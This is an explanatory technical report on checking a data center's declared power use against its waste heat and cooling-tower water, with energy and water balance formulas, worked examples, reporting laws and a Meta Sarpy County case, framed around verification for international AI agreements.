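# Checking a Data Center's Declared Power Use by Its Cooling Water and Waste Heat

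## Why does waste heat give a second account of a facility's electricity use?

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. It draws electricity day and night, and almost all of it turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to carry outdoors. An outsider can therefore work out a site's power use from either its electricity meters or its heat. The second method is useful mainly to someone who does not fully trust the meters or the operator who reads them.

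Large artificial intelligence (AI) sites are the main reason for interest in the method. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, expects AI data centers in the United States to need a combined 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5 percent of the country's average generation capacity. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have states declare their big computing sites and let other states check. Declared power is the electricity use or power draw that an operator or state reports for a facility. A heat-side estimate is a figure inferred from heat, water or cooling equipment. The check compares the two.

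### Electricity in, heat out

Draw an imaginary boundary around the whole site. Conservation of energy requires that, over any period,

electricity in = heat out + change in stored energy.

There is no term for the computing itself because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. They work by charging and discharging tiny circuits, and each time the current heats the material it passes through. An aluminum smelter stores a good part of its electricity in the metal it ships, but a finished answer or trained AI model is a pattern on a storage device and holds next to no energy. *A Control Co-Design Framework to Optimize Sustainability* (2026) treats the electrical power entering a server rack as heat, and adds a term for the warming of the rack. The French company Qarnot heats homes with computing nodes, which *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes as electric radiators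 from a thermal point of view.

The light and electrical signals that leave a data center carry very little energy. An optical transmitter puts about a milliwatt into its fiber, and an amplified long-distance line carries perhaps 100 milliwatts. Ten thousand fibers at 100 milliwatts each would carry away one kilowatt (kW), a hundred-thousandth of the draw of a 100-megawatt (MW) site. Light that passes between servers inside the building becomes heat there.

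The storage term matters more, at least over minutes. Steel racks, concrete floors, and the water in pipes and tanks all warm up when the load rises, so the heat leaving the site lags behind the electricity arriving. Batteries also store energy while they charge. A tank holding 1,000 cubic meters of water absorbs about 5.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) as it warms by 5°C, which a 130 MW site draws in under three minutes. The storage term is negligible over a year, when the same site uses more than a million MWh.

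### The path of the heat

In an AI data center, the heat starts out very concentrated. According to Epoch AI, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 processors in a cabinet just over two meters tall and draws over 100 kW, roughly ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at that density, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant then passes its heat to a separate water circuit. Memory, storage and voltage regulators may still depend on air, so *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) splits a server's heat into a liquid-cooled part and an air-cooled part.

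Warm water from the building commonly goes to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second circuit. That circuit may end in a cooling tower, which cools water by evaporating part of it into a stream of air. An air-cooled chiller needs no tower because fans draw outdoor air over its coils, and no water evaporates. An operator can also discharge warm water into a river, a practice US law regulates. The transfer of heat to the air, to water or to a heat customer is called heat rejection.

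The machines along this path also turn the electricity they use into heat. Friction in the pumps warms the water, fans warm the air they move, and transformers lose a little of the power passing through them as heat. Compressors usually add the most. A chiller that removes 100 MW of heat from a building and uses 15 MW of electricity to do so must reject 115 MW of heat outdoors. So the heat crossing the site boundary corresponds to all the electricity used on site, including the electricity used for cooling.

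But the heat leaves the site by more than one route. Transformers in the yard and fans on top of the cooling towers warm the outside air directly, so their heat never enters the water circuit. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) describes a computing cluster in which every component was liquid-cooled, including the power supplies and network switches. The warm-water circuit still removed heat equal to only about 90 percent of the electrical power the cluster consumed. Conservation of energy applies to the whole site, so the heat measured in one pipe accounts for only part of the electricity used.

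### IT power, facility power, PUE and WUE

IT power is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. The industry's standard ratio of the two is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over some period, usually a year. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and losses used no energy.

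Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Some authors also count the water that power plants consume to generate the electricity. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes this "source" WUE from the direct, on-site figure. Only on-site water is relevant to the heat leaving the facility.

Take a site whose IT power averages 100 MW over a year, with a PUE of 1.3 and a WUE of 1 liter per kilowatt-hour:

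- Facility power averages 100 × 1.3 = 130 MW, and so does the heat leaving the site.
- IT energy is 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh, and facility energy is 1,138,800 MWh.
- On-site water use is 876 million liters.

To estimate IT power from 130 MW of measured heat, a checker must divide by the PUE. A PUE of 1.3 gives 100 MW, but if the true PUE is 1.2, the answer is 108 MW. The operator usually supplies the PUE, so the check then relies on part of the declaration it is meant to test. Comparing heat with declared facility power avoids this problem. Electricity metering has the same difficulty. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the more equipment a meter covers besides the AI chips, the more the checker has to estimate and subtract, and each subtraction introduces error.

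### Three quantities a checker might want

A site's power use can mean at least three things: the most power it could draw, the power it is drawing now, or the energy it used over the past year. Different physical evidence is relevant to each.

| Quantity | Unit | Heat-side evidence | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the site could draw | MW | Number and size of chillers, cooling towers and fans | Operators install spare units and build ahead of demand |
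| What it draws now | MW | Thermal images; meters on coolant loops | An image covers one moment, a meter one circuit |
| Energy used over a year | MWh | Water volumes; running totals from loop meters | Water use depends on weather and on the type of cooling |

A coolant loop is a closed circuit of liquid that carries heat from the servers to outdoor equipment. A heat meter on the loop calculates the heat flow using the liquid's flow rate and temperature change.

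The three figures can differ widely even when the operator reports them honestly. Suppose a facility has cooling equipment for 150 MW, draws 80 MW on the afternoon when a satellite passes over, and uses 800,000 MWh in the year, an average of 91 MW. A checker who compared the 150 MW of cooling capacity with the 91 MW average and concluded that 59 MW was missing would be making a basic mistake, which is easy to make when a declaration lists "power" without specifying which kind.

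### What a mismatch means

Suppose the operator declares 130 MW of facility power and the heat-side estimate for the same period is 150 MW. The extra heat must have a source, so if the estimate is right, energy is entering the site by a route the declaration omits. This could be a second grid connection or on-site generators, whose output need not pass through the grid operator's meter. On-site generation is not unusual, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to rely on its own gas-fired power at first and connect to the grid later. But on-site generation complicates the comparison, because generators also release a good deal of heat from their fuel, and a thermal image of the whole site would include that heat along with the heat from the electricity used.

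Before concluding that an operator hid electricity use, a checker needs to confirm that the declared and estimated figures cover the same equipment. If the operator declared IT power and the checker estimated facility power, a PUE of 1.3 makes the estimate 30 percent higher than the declared figure even if the operator hid nothing.

Now suppose the declaration is 130 MW and the heat-side estimate is 100 MW. Either the site uses less electricity than the operator reports, or some of it is going elsewhere. An electricity meter at the gate cannot show which, because it would read 130 MW and match the utility's bill even if a cable carried 30 MW onward to an undeclared hall. An operator could also have reasons to inflate its declaration, though this looks more innocent than diverting power. It might want to reserve room for later growth under an agreed limit, or to cover in advance for power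 it means to divert.

A shortfall and an excess can both have innocent explanations, but a shortfall has more of them, so it is weaker evidence than an excess of the same size. Any unmeasured heat lowers the estimate, whether it goes into a river, into a district heating network or off the transformers in the yard. The checker has to show that no such route exists before concluding that a shortfall means power was diverted.

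Agreement between the two figures supports only the declared power use. A watt used to train an AI model warms the water exactly as much as a watt used for weather forecasting or electric heaters. The amount of computing is also uncertain. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around half of the chips' theoretical maximum rate, so the same amount of energy can yield quite different amounts of useful work. They also judge broad measurements such as power draw too coarse to verify what kind of AI work a site did. Heat measurements are coarser still, because the warming and cooling of the water smooths out fluctuations. To learn what the chips computed, researchers instead look at the electrical signals of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

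### Heat in proposals for AI agreements

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mention heat mostly as a way of finding data centers that a state has not declared. In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for this because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. They note that a state could evade it by, for example, building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. They list energy monitoring as a separate method. However, they cite a precedent closer to auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities.

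Later work also emphasized searching. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that thermal images might identify operating data centers because the buildings may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. But they were doubtful about relying on such searches and recommended tracking AI chips from the factory onward. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty and expect sites with more than 10,000 high-end AI chips to have distinctive thermal signatures.

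In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the policies in eight proposals by purpose. Six of the proposals include satellite surveillance, which covers both visible and infrared images, and they class all of it as a way to detect hidden capacity. For sites already under monitoring, they list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on or beside the chips, and re-running declared workloads, but nothing on heat.

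That omission is understandable, because an inspector who can enter the building and attach a power meter has less need of the cooling system. The reason to measure heat anyway is to account for electricity that bypasses the meter, and a few passages in this literature come close to making that argument. Scher and colleagues would also use remote sensing to independently validate declared facilities, though they expect it to reveal only "major discrepancies" between declared and actual infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which inspectors use only electricity data to compare a site's actual draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. They suggest thermal imaging or cooling data for a simpler check, as possible confirmation that chips an operator claims to have switched off are really off.

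A footnote by Baker and colleagues comes closest to the comparison described here. They write that inspectors may need to make sure that a data center has no hidden power cables or unmetered backup generators, and could sanity-check the metered power against the cooling infrastructure, the electrical infrastructure and the heat emissions. The footnote gives no figure for how closely the numbers should agree.

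## How much electricity can be inferred from evaporated water?

Evaporating one liter of water takes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a checker who knows how much water a site's cooling towers evaporated can calculate how much heat the evaporation removed. Almost all of that heat began as electricity. The result is imprecise because a water meter records all the water flowing into a tower, only part of which evaporates, and because some heat leaves the tower by warming the air rather than evaporating water.

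### How a cooling tower works

Pumps send warm water to the top of the tower, where nozzles spread it over the fill, thin plastic sheets or splash bars that give the water a large surface. Fans move outdoor air through the fill. A small part of the water evaporates, drawing heat from the rest. If the air is cooler than the water, it also absorbs heat from the water directly. Warm, nearly saturated air leaves the tower, while the cooled water collects in a basin at the bottom and is pumped back to the building.

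A cooling tower loses latent heat by evaporating water and sensible heat by warming the air. The latent share is the fraction of the tower's heat that leaves by evaporation.

ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, states the principle the method depends on, which is that the heat a tower gives off always equals the heat load on it. With the same servers, a larger tower returns colder water but gives off the same amount of heat. The wet-bulb temperature limits how cold the water can get. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) defines it as the lowest temperature that air can reach by evaporative cooling. The gap between the wet-bulb temperature and the ordinary air temperature, called the dry-bulb temperature, is widest in dry air.

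In a closed-circuit tower, the liquid from the building stays inside coils while separate water runs over the outside. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modeled this type because it keeps dirt out of the liquid that cools the servers. The balances below apply to both types.

### The water balance

Evaporation removes pure water and leaves the dissolved salts behind. Without some way of removing them, the tower water would get saltier until scale blocked the fill. Operators therefore drain some of the salty water, called blowdown, and replace all the losses with fresh make-up water. A little water also escapes as drift, the droplets that the air stream carries out of the tower. So, over any period in which the basin level ends where it began,

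make-up = evaporation + blowdown + drift.

The cycles of concentration are the number of times saltier the tower water is than the make-up water. Suppose the tower runs at four cycles and drift is negligible. Each liter of blowdown then carries away the salt that arrived in four liters of make-up, so make-up must be four times blowdown, and the other three liters must have evaporated. In general,

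blowdown = evaporation / (cycles − 1),

make-up = evaporation × cycles / (cycles − 1).

At two cycles half the make-up water evaporates, at four cycles three-quarters, and at eight cycles seven-eighths.

### The heat balance and the 1.48-liter benchmark

The second balance connects the evaporated water to heat:

heat = evaporation × latent heat of water / latent share.

The latent heat of water is the energy needed to evaporate one kilogram. Zhang and colleagues approximate it as 2,501 − 2.361*T* kilojoules, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius of the air leaving the tower. At 30°C this comes to 2,430 kilojoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so a tower that rejects all its heat by evaporation evaporates about 3,600 / 2,430 = 1.48 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat. The figure changes little with temperature, from 1.46 liters at 15°C to 1.50 at 40°C.

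Unlike WUE, the benchmark counts only evaporated water and divides it by all the heat that reaches the tower, not by IT energy. A site with a PUE of 1.2 that removes all its heat by evaporation, in towers running at four cycles of concentration, would therefore have a WUE of 1.48 × 4/3 × 1.2, or about 2.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, even with no fault or misreporting.

### A worked example

Suppose towers reject a steady 100 MW, with a latent share of 80 percent and four cycles of concentration. Over one day:

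- The heat is 100 MW × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million MJ.
- Evaporation removes 80 percent of it, or 6.91 million MJ.
- At 2.43 MJ per kilogram, that takes 2.84 million kilograms of water, or about 2,840 cubic meters.
- Blowdown is a third of evaporation, about 950 cubic meters.
- Make-up is the sum of the two, about 3,790 cubic meters.

A checker has to work backward from the utility's meter reading of 3,790 cubic meters, without knowing the cycles or the latent share. Suppose the cycles could be anywhere from 3 to 8 and the latent share anywhere from 65 to 95 percent. The reading could then correspond to anything from 75 MW of heat (at 3 cycles and 95 percent) to 144 MW (at 8 cycles and 65 percent), so declarations of 80 MW and 140 MW would both pass.

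A meter on the blowdown removes the first unknown, because subtracting blowdown from make-up gives evaporation. The range then narrows to 84–123 MW, and all of the remaining uncertainty is about the latent share.

### How realistic the ranges are

Three to eight cycles is a reasonable range, but some towers fall outside it. Beychok, in *Cooling tower operational relationships*, puts refinery towers at 3 to 7 and some large power plants much higher. Zhang and colleagues assume 9 for data centers, and an example in *UFC 3-240-13FN*, a US military engineering manual, comes to 10. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) says 70 to 90 percent of withdrawn water typically evaporates, which corresponds to 3.3 to 10 cycles. One Google campus it lists evaporates only 58 percent, or 2.4 cycles if all the water goes to towers.

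Widening the range from 3–8 cycles to 2.4–10 widens the estimate based on make-up water alone to 65–148 MW. Most of the added uncertainty is at the low end, because dropping from 3 cycles to 2.4 cuts the evaporated fraction from 67 to 58 percent, while rising from 8 to 10 only increases it from 87.5 to 90 percent.

The range for the latent share is more of a problem. Standard figures fall well within it. *Chiller Plant Efficiency Series* (2026), a trade article, gives 85 to 90 percent. ASHRAE's rule of thumb is that about 1 percent of the circulating water evaporates for each 12.5°F (6.9°C) the tower cools it. Cooling a kilogram of water by that much releases 29 kilojoules, and evaporating a hundredth of a kilogram takes 24.3, so the rule implies a latent share of about 84 percent. But the rule describes typical design conditions, usually a warm day. ASHRAE adds that average seasonal evaporation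 is lower, because cooler air takes up more sensible heat.

In cold weather, the share of heat removed by evaporation can fall below 65 percent. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Water-Energy Balance in Evaporative Cooling Towers*, some systems shed over 40 percent of their heat without evaporation when the air is cool.

The latent share, which is the heat removed by evaporation as a percentage of the heat from the servers, can exceed 100 percent. When hot, dry air enters a tower, the water cools the air, so evaporation has to remove that heat as well as the heat from the servers. Zhang and colleagues note this effect, and their simulation results suggest it can be large. Their highest annual WUE is 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour, at nine cycles of concentration, and the PUE of their evaporative systems never exceeds 1.18. Those figures are compatible only if the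 latent share averaged about 130 percent over the year. Although this result is simulated, not measured, a checker in a desert should take it seriously. Capping the share at 95 percent there would overstate the heat by about 40 percent, and an honest operator would appear to be hiding a large load.

### Using weather data and a tower model

A checker can estimate the latent share from public weather data, using the wet-bulb and dry-bulb temperatures, or either one with the humidity. Wet-bulb temperature alone is not enough. ASHRAE's chapter compares two airstreams with the same wet-bulb temperature but different dry-bulb temperatures. The tower rejects the same total heat into both, but it evaporates more water into the warmer, drier one.

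A simple model makes the same assumption as Zhang and colleagues, that air leaves the tower saturated. The heat and moisture content of the incoming air are known. Adding the heat the air picks up in the tower gives the heat content of the outgoing air, which determines its temperature and moisture because it is saturated. The increase in moisture is the amount of water evaporated. The table applies this method to the example above, at sea level, with each kilogram of air picking up 30 kilojoules. The towers evaporate 2,840 cubic meters a day in every row.

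| Outdoor air | Latent share | Heat rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C, 80% relative humidity | 60% | 133 MW |
| 15°C, 60% relative humidity | 77% | 104 MW |
| 25°C, 50% relative humidity | 93% | 86 MW |
| 35°C, 20% relative humidity | 123% | 65 MW |

The same volume of evaporated water can mean twice as much heat on a cold, damp day as on a hot, dry one, so a fixed conversion factor would be a poor choice where the weather varies by season.

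Airflow also affects the latent share, because faster fans spread the same heat over more air. On the 15°C day, the share rises from 75 to 88 percent when the heat picked up per kilogram of air falls from 35 to 15 kilojoules. A checker who knew the weather and the blowdown but not the fan speed would therefore estimate 91 to 106 MW, compared with 84 to 123 MW without the weather. Airflow makes almost no difference at 5°C, but at 25°C the same change raises the share from 90 to 114 percent.

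Knowing the fan speeds and the operator's target water temperatures would narrow the estimate further. Zhang and colleagues' model adjusts the airflow until the water leaves the tower at the required temperature. A checker could similarly assume a heat load for each hour, calculate the evaporation, compare it with the meter readings, and adjust the load until the two agree. The software already exists. The building simulation program EnergyPlus, whose documentation Big Ladder Software publishes, includes models of single-speed, two-speed and variable-speed towers.

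A checker who has only an annual water total also has to assume how the load varied over the year. A site whose load peaks in summer will evaporate more water than one that uses the same energy evenly throughout the year. Monthly readings considerably reduce the error from this assumption.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) does a similar calculation in reverse for power plants. Its *Thermoelectric Power Water-Use Model* calculates each plant's waste heat from its fuel and electricity output, then uses that heat, along with air and water temperatures, wind speed and elevation, to estimate evaporation. The USGS's *Water withdrawal and consumption estimates for thermoelectric power plants* covers 1,122 plants for 2015 and does not rely on the water use that operators report. In *Withdrawal and consumption of water by thermoelectric power plants*, Diehl and Harris (2014) compared earlier model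 results with operators' figures and concluded from the differences that plants could report more consistently and accurately. This is a useful precedent for auditing declarations with physics, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a disagreement between a model and a report isn't enough to tell which one is wrong.

### What to measure, and what distorts it

The basic measurements are flow and conductivity on both the make-up and blowdown lines, and hourly wet-bulb and dry-bulb temperatures near the tower intake. Conductivity indicates how much dissolved salt the water contains, so dividing the blowdown reading by the make-up reading gives the cycles of concentration. The Texas Water Development Board already recommends metering make-up and blowdown, monitoring both daily, and controlling blowdown by conductivity, purely to save water.

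Even with a blowdown meter, knowing the cycles from conductivity helps to find leaks. *WaterSense at Work Section 6.3 Cooling Towers* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, includes leaks and overflows as a separate term in the water balance. Suppose the basin in the worked example leaks 190 cubic meters a day and the operator drains that much less as blowdown. Subtracting metered blowdown from make-up now overstates evaporation by almost 7 percent, so 100 MW looks like 107. But the leaking water takes its salt with it, so conductivity still indicates four cycles and gives the correct evaporation. The meters show five times as much make-up as blowdown, and the mismatch with the four cycles shows that water is being lost elsewhere.

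The mismatch does not show where water is being lost. A broken supply pipe between the make-up meter and the tower would produce the same mismatch, but the evaporation calculated from conductivity would then be wrong. Treatment chemicals also raise conductivity, while scale removes salt from the water, so a checker should expect some mismatch even in a sound system.

Drift is a minor problem in a modern tower. ASHRAE puts the maximum at 0.001 to 0.005 percent of the circulating water when the tower has efficient drift eliminators, the baffles that catch droplets. Our 100 MW example would circulate about 370,000 cubic meters a day if the water cooled by 5.6°C on each pass, so drift would be under 20 cubic meters a day, or half a percent of make-up. For fan-driven towers without eliminators, Beychok gives 0.1 to 0.3 percent, or 370 to 1,100 cubic meters a day in our example. Drift carries salt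 just as blowdown does, so the conductivity method would correct for it, but simple subtraction would count it as evaporation.

Water stored in the basin mainly affects short measurements. A basin holding five minutes' flow for the same towers would contain about 1,300 cubic meters. If an operator drained it for cleaning and refilled it, that day's make-up would be a third too high, but the effect over a year is negligible.

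Site-wide water meters introduce different errors because they also count water used for toilets, irrigation and any humidifiers that keep the air in the computer rooms from getting too dry. Humidifier water absorbs heat as it evaporates. If the building vents the moist air, that heat leaves without reaching the cooling towers, so a whole-site estimate should include it. If the moisture condenses on the cooling coils instead, the heat goes back into the chilled water and the towers reject it later, so counting the humidifier water would count the heat twice. A separate meter on the towers' make-up water avoids most of these errors.

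The operator's control settings can matter more than any of these errors. Closed-circuit towers can run dry, with the spray off, whenever the air is cool enough. Zhang and colleagues varied the outdoor temperature at which the spray comes on while keeping the IT load the same. The median WUE was 1.21 liters per kilowatt-hour when the spray came on at 1°C, 0.82 at 10°C, and 0.37 at 20°C. A checker who doesn't know when the towers ran wet can infer little from an annual water total, so the spray pumps' operating log is also worth collecting.

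### The heat that chillers add

Where cooling towers serve chillers, the heat they reject includes heat from the electricity that runs the chillers' compressors. ASHRAE explains that a ton of cooling is 12,000 British thermal units (Btu) an hour at the chiller, while a nominal ton at the tower is 15,000, because compressors were historically assumed to add 25 percent to the building's heat. At that ratio, a tower load of 100 MW includes 80 MW from the building and 20 MW from the compressors. Newer compressors add much less. If they add 15 percent, the building accounts for 87 MW of the same load.

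Only a checker who wants to estimate IT power has to correct for the heat the chillers add. The correction changes with the season because many sites switch the chillers off when outdoor conditions allow. Cooler weather then lowers water use both because a smaller share of the heat is removed by evaporation and because there is less heat to remove. A checker who ignored this could mistake a normal winter drop in water use for a drop in computing.

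The calculation is simpler for sites designed for warm coolant. Zhang and colleagues find that evaporative systems can do without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year in every climate zone they modeled if the water entering the racks can be as warm as 33°C. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses warm-water cooling and produces 8 to 28 MW of waste heat, depending on its workload. Jadhav and Liu (2026) model Frontier in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. They set the heat leaving the cooling towers equal to the computers' heat plus the work of the pumps, with no compressor term to estimate.

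### Tests against known heat

The best measurements of evaporation against a known heat load come from laboratory experiments that the German engineer M. Poppe published in 1973. Poppe used a special counterflow tower, in which air moves up against the falling water, and measured the loss of water volume precisely over long periods. *Prediction of Evaporation Losses in Wet Cooling Towers* (Qureshi and Zubair, 2006) used 22 of these measurements to test ASHRAE's rule of thumb for evaporation. The rule was off by about 6 percent on average and by up to 12.85 percent. It predicted too little evaporation in 20 of the 22 cases, so a checker who used it to convert water into heat would usually overestimate the heat, by as much as 15 percent.

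Their own formula reduced the largest error to 6.6 percent. It gives the percentage of circulating water that evaporates as

*R* / (7 − *D*^1.1 / *A*),

where *R* is the drop in water temperature across the tower, *D* is the dry-bulb minus the wet-bulb temperature, and *A* is the temperature of the incoming hot water minus the wet-bulb temperature, all in degrees Celsius. The formula is more useful to a checker than it first appears. The heat rejected is also proportional to *R* and to the water flow, so both cancel out of the ratio of evaporation to heat. What remains is the weather and one water temperature. With a dry-bulb temperature of 25°C, a wet-bulb temperature of 18°C and hot water at 35°C, the latent share comes to 89 percent, and 2,840 cubic meters of evaporation a day corresponds to about 90 MW.

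The error at a working site is probably larger than 6.6 percent. Qureshi and Zubair tested the formula on the data that had guided its design, and all of Poppe's air temperatures were between about 19 and 26°C. Outside those conditions, they could compare the formula only with a mathematical model. The error then reached 15 percent in some hot, humid cases and more than 20 percent in some cases with air at 5 to 10°C, where the formula did no better than the rule of thumb. They advise against using it in such cold air, which rules out winter in many places where companies build data centers.

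A year of data from a small data center at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado provides a rougher test under real conditions. *Data Center Optimization Strategies* (Van Geet, 2019) reports that the IT load averaged 888 kW and the PUE was 1.034. Cooling towers removed 47 percent of the heat, or about 430 kW. A dry cooler removed 42 percent, and the rest warmed the building. Water use was 0.7 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, or 14.9 cubic meters a day.

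Van Geet does not give the cycles of concentration. Under the worked example's assumptions of four cycles and a latent share of 80 percent, the estimate from that water is 393 kW, about 9 percent too low. The full ranges of 3 to 8 cycles and 65 to 95 percent give 295 to 565 kW. The true figure is well inside this range, but many false ones would be too, and the central estimate is close partly by luck. The towers ran mainly in warm weather, when the latent share is probably above 80 percent. A higher share would lower the estimate further, and only more than four cycles could have offset that.

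The larger error would come from assuming that the towers removed all the site's heat. The total was about 920 kW, so someone who had only the water bill and didn't know about the dry cooler or the heated offices would have estimated the site's power at less than half the real figure.

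## What do published water records show when set against power use?

Most outsiders have only one annual water figure for a site or a whole company, which is less informative than the readings an inspector could take from the meters on a cooling tower's make-up and blowdown lines. The annual figure can still give a rough minimum for the power used at a campus that relies on cooling towers, but a checker can learn almost nothing from it if the campus seldom evaporates water.

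### Who publishes water figures

Google has published annual water figures for individual data center locations since late 2022, according to Latitude Media. The figures cover both withdrawal, the water a site takes in, and consumption, the part it does not return. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists the electricity use and water withdrawal of 18 company-owned data centers for 2020 to 2024. Microsoft began publishing water and power metrics for individual locations in 2026, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

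Amazon has disclosed the least of the four. It withdrew 2.5 billion gallons of water worldwide in 2025, according to its first published total, which Quartz (2026) covered in June. Amazon also reports an average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour but, as Axios notes, does not publish its electricity use.

Local utilities hold a separate set of records. Municipal systems supply 97 percent of the water that US data centers use, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, so someone other than the operator usually has a meter reading. These readings can be hard to get because operators often negotiate with local officials through shell companies and under secrecy agreements. Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, became public only after the city and *The Oregonian* settled a lawsuit. City records show that Google used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of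 the city's total, according to Latitude Media. A treaty inspector could presumably demand such records, which would make them more useful for verification than they have been for the press.

Permits and supply contracts are easier to find but set only upper limits. The industrial park that supplies Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, may withdraw 27.4 billion gallons a year, about 25 times what Google used there. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a planned Google campus has a contract for 2 million gallons a day. Cardinal News (2026) multiplied that by 365 and ranked the site among Google's largest. Google's Ben Townsend calls this the "peak capacity fallacy", because contracts cover demand on the hottest day of the year or during a fire.

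### What reporting laws require

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 comes closest to collecting the data a checker needs. Data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report to a European database. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European association, lists the 18 performance indicators, which include IT power demand, total energy consumption and water input. The European Commission should therefore receive energy and water figures for the same site and year.

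The first round of reporting fell well short of that. About 770 facilities reported, roughly 36 percent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Some member states submitted nothing. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute says in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that the data was often missing or too poor to give a clear picture of energy use. The public sees even less than the Commission because operators can withhold site figures as trade secrets, according to the Green Web Foundation.

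A draft EU rating scheme from March 2026 would grade data centers from A to G on PUE and WUE. Both ratios have IT energy in the denominator, so an operator that overstated its IT energy would improve both grades. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, the scheme would exempt sites supporting defense and civil protection, which might be the most important sites for a verification agreement to cover.

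In the United States, the states have moved first:

- **Nebraska** adopted Legislative Bill 1010 in 2026. Operators must report annual water use and annual electric demand by September 30 each year, according to Government Technology's *Google Commits to Water Conservation Around Its Data Centers*. The state is starting from very little: Grist's *Nebraska wants data centers to come clean about water usage* notes that it has no official count of its data centers.
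- **Utah** passed HB 76 in March 2026. Annual withdrawal stays public even when an operator claims that the rest of its report is confidential, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*.
- **New Jersey** enacted a law in August 2026 that requires reports twice a year on total energy, IT energy, cooling energy and peak daily water use. News From The States reports that the law limits what the public may see.
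- **California** had a bill before its legislature in May 2026, AB 1577, that would require monthly water and energy figures, according to DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water* (2026). The governor had vetoed an earlier water disclosure bill in 2025.

Nebraska's law calls for the most useful pair of figures. New Jersey's pairs water use on the peak day with energy use over half a year, so the two figures cover different periods. Utah's law covers only new data centers that use at least 75 acre-feet (about 93 million liters) of water a year, according to The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting*. Meta's existing campus at Eagle Mountain, Utah, withdrew 87 million liters in 2023 while drawing an average of 90 MW, so a new site like it could fall below the threshold.

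### Why reported WUE cannot check reported energy

Dividing an operator's published water use by its published WUE, in liters per kilowatt-hour, gives an implied energy use in kilowatt-hours. For Amazon, 2.5 billion gallons is 9.46 billion liters, and dividing by 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives about 79 terawatt-hours, an average of 9 gigawatts over the year.

But Amazon calculated the 0.12 by dividing its water use by its own energy figure, so dividing the water total by 0.12 only recovers that energy figure. The resulting 79 terawatt-hours may be useful to a journalist, since Amazon does not publish a total, but if Amazon's energy figure were false, the division would return the same false figure. The estimate is also shaky because it assumes that the water total and the average cover the same buildings.

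Suppose a site withdraws 120 million liters and its servers use 200 million kilowatt-hours, but the operator declares only 100 million. The true WUE is 0.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, but the operator reports 1.2. Dividing 120 million liters by 1.2 gives 100 million kilowatt-hours, which matches the false declaration. The EU's figures have the same weakness because the scheme calculates WUE from the energy and water that operators report.

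To avoid circular reasoning, a checker needs a conversion factor that does not depend on the operator's energy figure, such as the 1.48-liter evaporation benchmark. Reported WUE is then somewhat useful as a warning sign. A fully evaporative site at four cycles of concentration should have a WUE of around 2.4. If the operator left a third of its IT energy out of the declaration but reported its water honestly, the WUE would rise to 3.6, which would be hard to explain. The checker must know the site's cooling system well, however, and an operator willing to hide electricity use might underreport water too.

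Water projections can also make the check circular when they are calculated from power forecasts. A Desert Research Institute report on Nevada, for example, estimates cooling water needs under three assumed values of WUE. This is reasonable for planning, but a checker who mistook such a projection for a measurement and calculated power from it would only recover the original forecast.

### A full comparison: Meta in Sarpy County

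Meta's water and electricity figures for its campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, near Omaha, cover the same buildings and the same year. If the electricity figure is right, comparing the two shows how closely an outsider could have estimated the campus's power use from water alone. Because Meta supplies both figures, the comparison tests the method but is not an independent check on Meta.

In 2024 the campus used 1,258,239 MWh of electricity, an average of 143 MW, and withdrew 142 million liters of water. From the water:

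- If every liter evaporated, the water absorbed about 95,900 MWh of heat, an average of 11 MW.
- With a latent share of 65 percent, the total is about 148,000 MWh, or 17 MW.
- Any blowdown would lower both figures.

Even the higher estimate leaves 126 MW, or 88 percent of the electricity, unaccounted for. The campus would have needed about 13 times as much water to remove all the heat by evaporation.

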